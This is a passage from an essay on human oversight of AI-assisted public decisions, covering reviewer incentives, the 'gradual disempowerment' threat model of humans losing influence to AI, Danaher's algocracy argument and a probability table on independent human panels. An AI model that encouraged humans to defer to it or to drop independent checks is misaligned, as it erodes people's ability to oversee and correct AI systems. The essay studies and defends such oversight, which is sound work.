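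One of the five principles of oversight in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overruling a system should not harm anybody's career, even if it slows down the work. Polish counsellors and Spanish police officers both had practical reasons not to change a score, which suggests that such consequences matter. But if refusing has no consequences for the reviewer, a cautious person might refuse far too often. An employer should protect reviewers who make honest mistakes and still track how often each reviewer's refusals turn out to be right.

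### What many small changes add up to

An organisation may have a good reason to end any one review, but many such decisions together could produce a result nobody would have chosen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people could lose their influence over governments, the economy and culture this way, without any AI seizing power.

They argue that governments serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and these people can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, elections and oversight boards might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass and even what the existing law is. People who wanted to review those systems might need more AI to do it. Competition would make this hard to resist, because companies and states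 that insisted on careful human oversight would fall behind those that didn't.

This is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People might also react before they had lost much. The recovery of American grand juries is encouraging, but it also supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The jurors' refusals mattered only because prosecutors still needed 12 citizens to agree. If software had decided whether there was probable cause, nobody could have refused.

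Before ending a review, an organisation should ask whether people could restart it. Restarting it requires some people who can still do the work without the machine. The World Economic Forum article proposes that professionals who use AI should regularly practise without it, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

### A panel without AI advisers

Moral and political questions are harder, because planting errors and measuring how many reviewers catch requires a right answer. For example, a parliamentary committee might use AI advisers to decide how much people today should sacrifice for future generations, while a panel of citizens discusses the same question without AI and may refuse the committee's conclusion. The works discussed here address public decisions in general, so applying their arguments to such a panel is an inference.

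Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the case for deferring to those who know more, which the political philosopher David Estlund formulated in order to resist it:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. Some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people make them.

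Danaher extends this argument from experts to algorithms. If a committee with AI advisers foresees more consequences, notices more contradictions and has fewer prejudices than the panel, it seems the panel should defer to the committee. A less accurate panel would usually be wrong when it disagreed with the committee.

One reply is that nobody can establish the second premise for a question whose answer can't be checked. We can count how many released defendants commit crimes, but we have no way to measure how often a committee has been right about what we owe to future generations. If an AI adviser has an excellent record of predicting what policies will cost, the panel has good reason to accept its forecast, but little evidence about how much weight the future deserves.

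However, the panel can't show that it is right either. Green's table would leave such questions mainly to people, because they need a lot of discretion, and would allow AI only where research shows a benefit. If no research could ever show one, AI would have no part in the final judgment. Nobody requires the same proof from people, so the rule needs some other justification.

Danaher argues that a public decision needs a good outcome, but that people must also be able to take part in it and understand it. He quotes the writer Evgeny Morozov, who imagines a future in which phones warn us before we do something wrong, while "the system's algorithms do the moral calculus on their own". People might behave better in such a world without knowing why. Danaher also considers giving everyone a private AI assistant to help them follow complicated decisions, but fears that people would then just accept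 the assistant's advice and stop shaping their own lives.

Danaher accepts that the benefits of algorithms may outweigh the loss of understanding, so he doesn't conclude that governments should give them up. Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that people's inability to follow a decision makes it illegitimate only when it leads to violations of their rights or of duties owed to them. He adds that standards made for human rulers may not apply to algorithms. In the imagined parliament, though, human politicians make the decision, so they would presumably still owe citizens an explanation.

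The panel could help enforce that duty, but only if it understands the committee's reasons. Danaher doubts that human reviewers can do this in general, because ordinary people would need experts to explain the algorithm and would then depend on the experts. If the AI adviser did the explaining, the panel would have an AI adviser after all. A rule could instead require the committee to write down reasons that the panel can follow unaided, and let the panel refuse any conclusion that lacked them. The panel would then sometimes reject a good conclusion because the argument for it was too complicated.

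### Why a less accurate panel can still be useful

The panel may also be valuable because its mistakes differ from the committee's. Suppose a moral question has two possible answers and one is right. The committee finds it 90% of the time and the panel 70%, and their errors are independent. On average, they will agree in 66 of 100 cases and disagree in 34.

| | Cases | Chance that the committee is wrong |
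|---|---|---|
| Before the panel meets | 100 | 10% |
| Panel agrees | 66 | 5% |
| Panel disagrees | 34 | 21% |

The committee is still probably right when the panel disagrees, but the chance of a mistake has doubled. The panel is a more useful check than a second committee that used the same AI adviser and made all the same mistakes. That second committee would also be right 90% of the time, which is more often than the panel, but we would learn nothing from its agreement.

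What should happen after a refusal depends on the stakes. A final veto would block 27 right conclusions to stop seven wrong ones, so it makes sense only if a wrong conclusion does about four times as much harm as losing a right one. A refusal could instead send the question back to the committee. If a second look finds half of the mistakes and never overturns a right conclusion, the delay is worthwhile when a mistake does over ten times as much harm as the delay. A mistaken conclusion that would bind people for centuries could easily do that much harm.

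If moral questions have no right answers, these percentages mean nothing. The disagreement still suggests that the conclusion may depend on the advisers, and that people thinking for themselves might not accept it.

Keeping the panel independent would take some effort. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get more and more of their news and culture through AI, so members could arrive with an AI adviser's opinions even if they never consult one during meetings. Regular practice at arguing without AI might help, as might drawing members from groups that use different AI systems or none.

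Parliament would also need to know whether the panel was using its judgment. It could borrow the method of the trial in which coin flips decided what an AI agent recommended to analysts. Advisers would argue for opposite conclusions, and each version would go to a different panel. If nine panels in ten approved whichever conclusion they received, they would probably be approving anything well written. But a panel that exists to stop indefensible conclusions could reasonably accept either one if both were defensible. The test should therefore also include some arguments that deliberately contradict themselves or leave out a group whom the policy would hurt.
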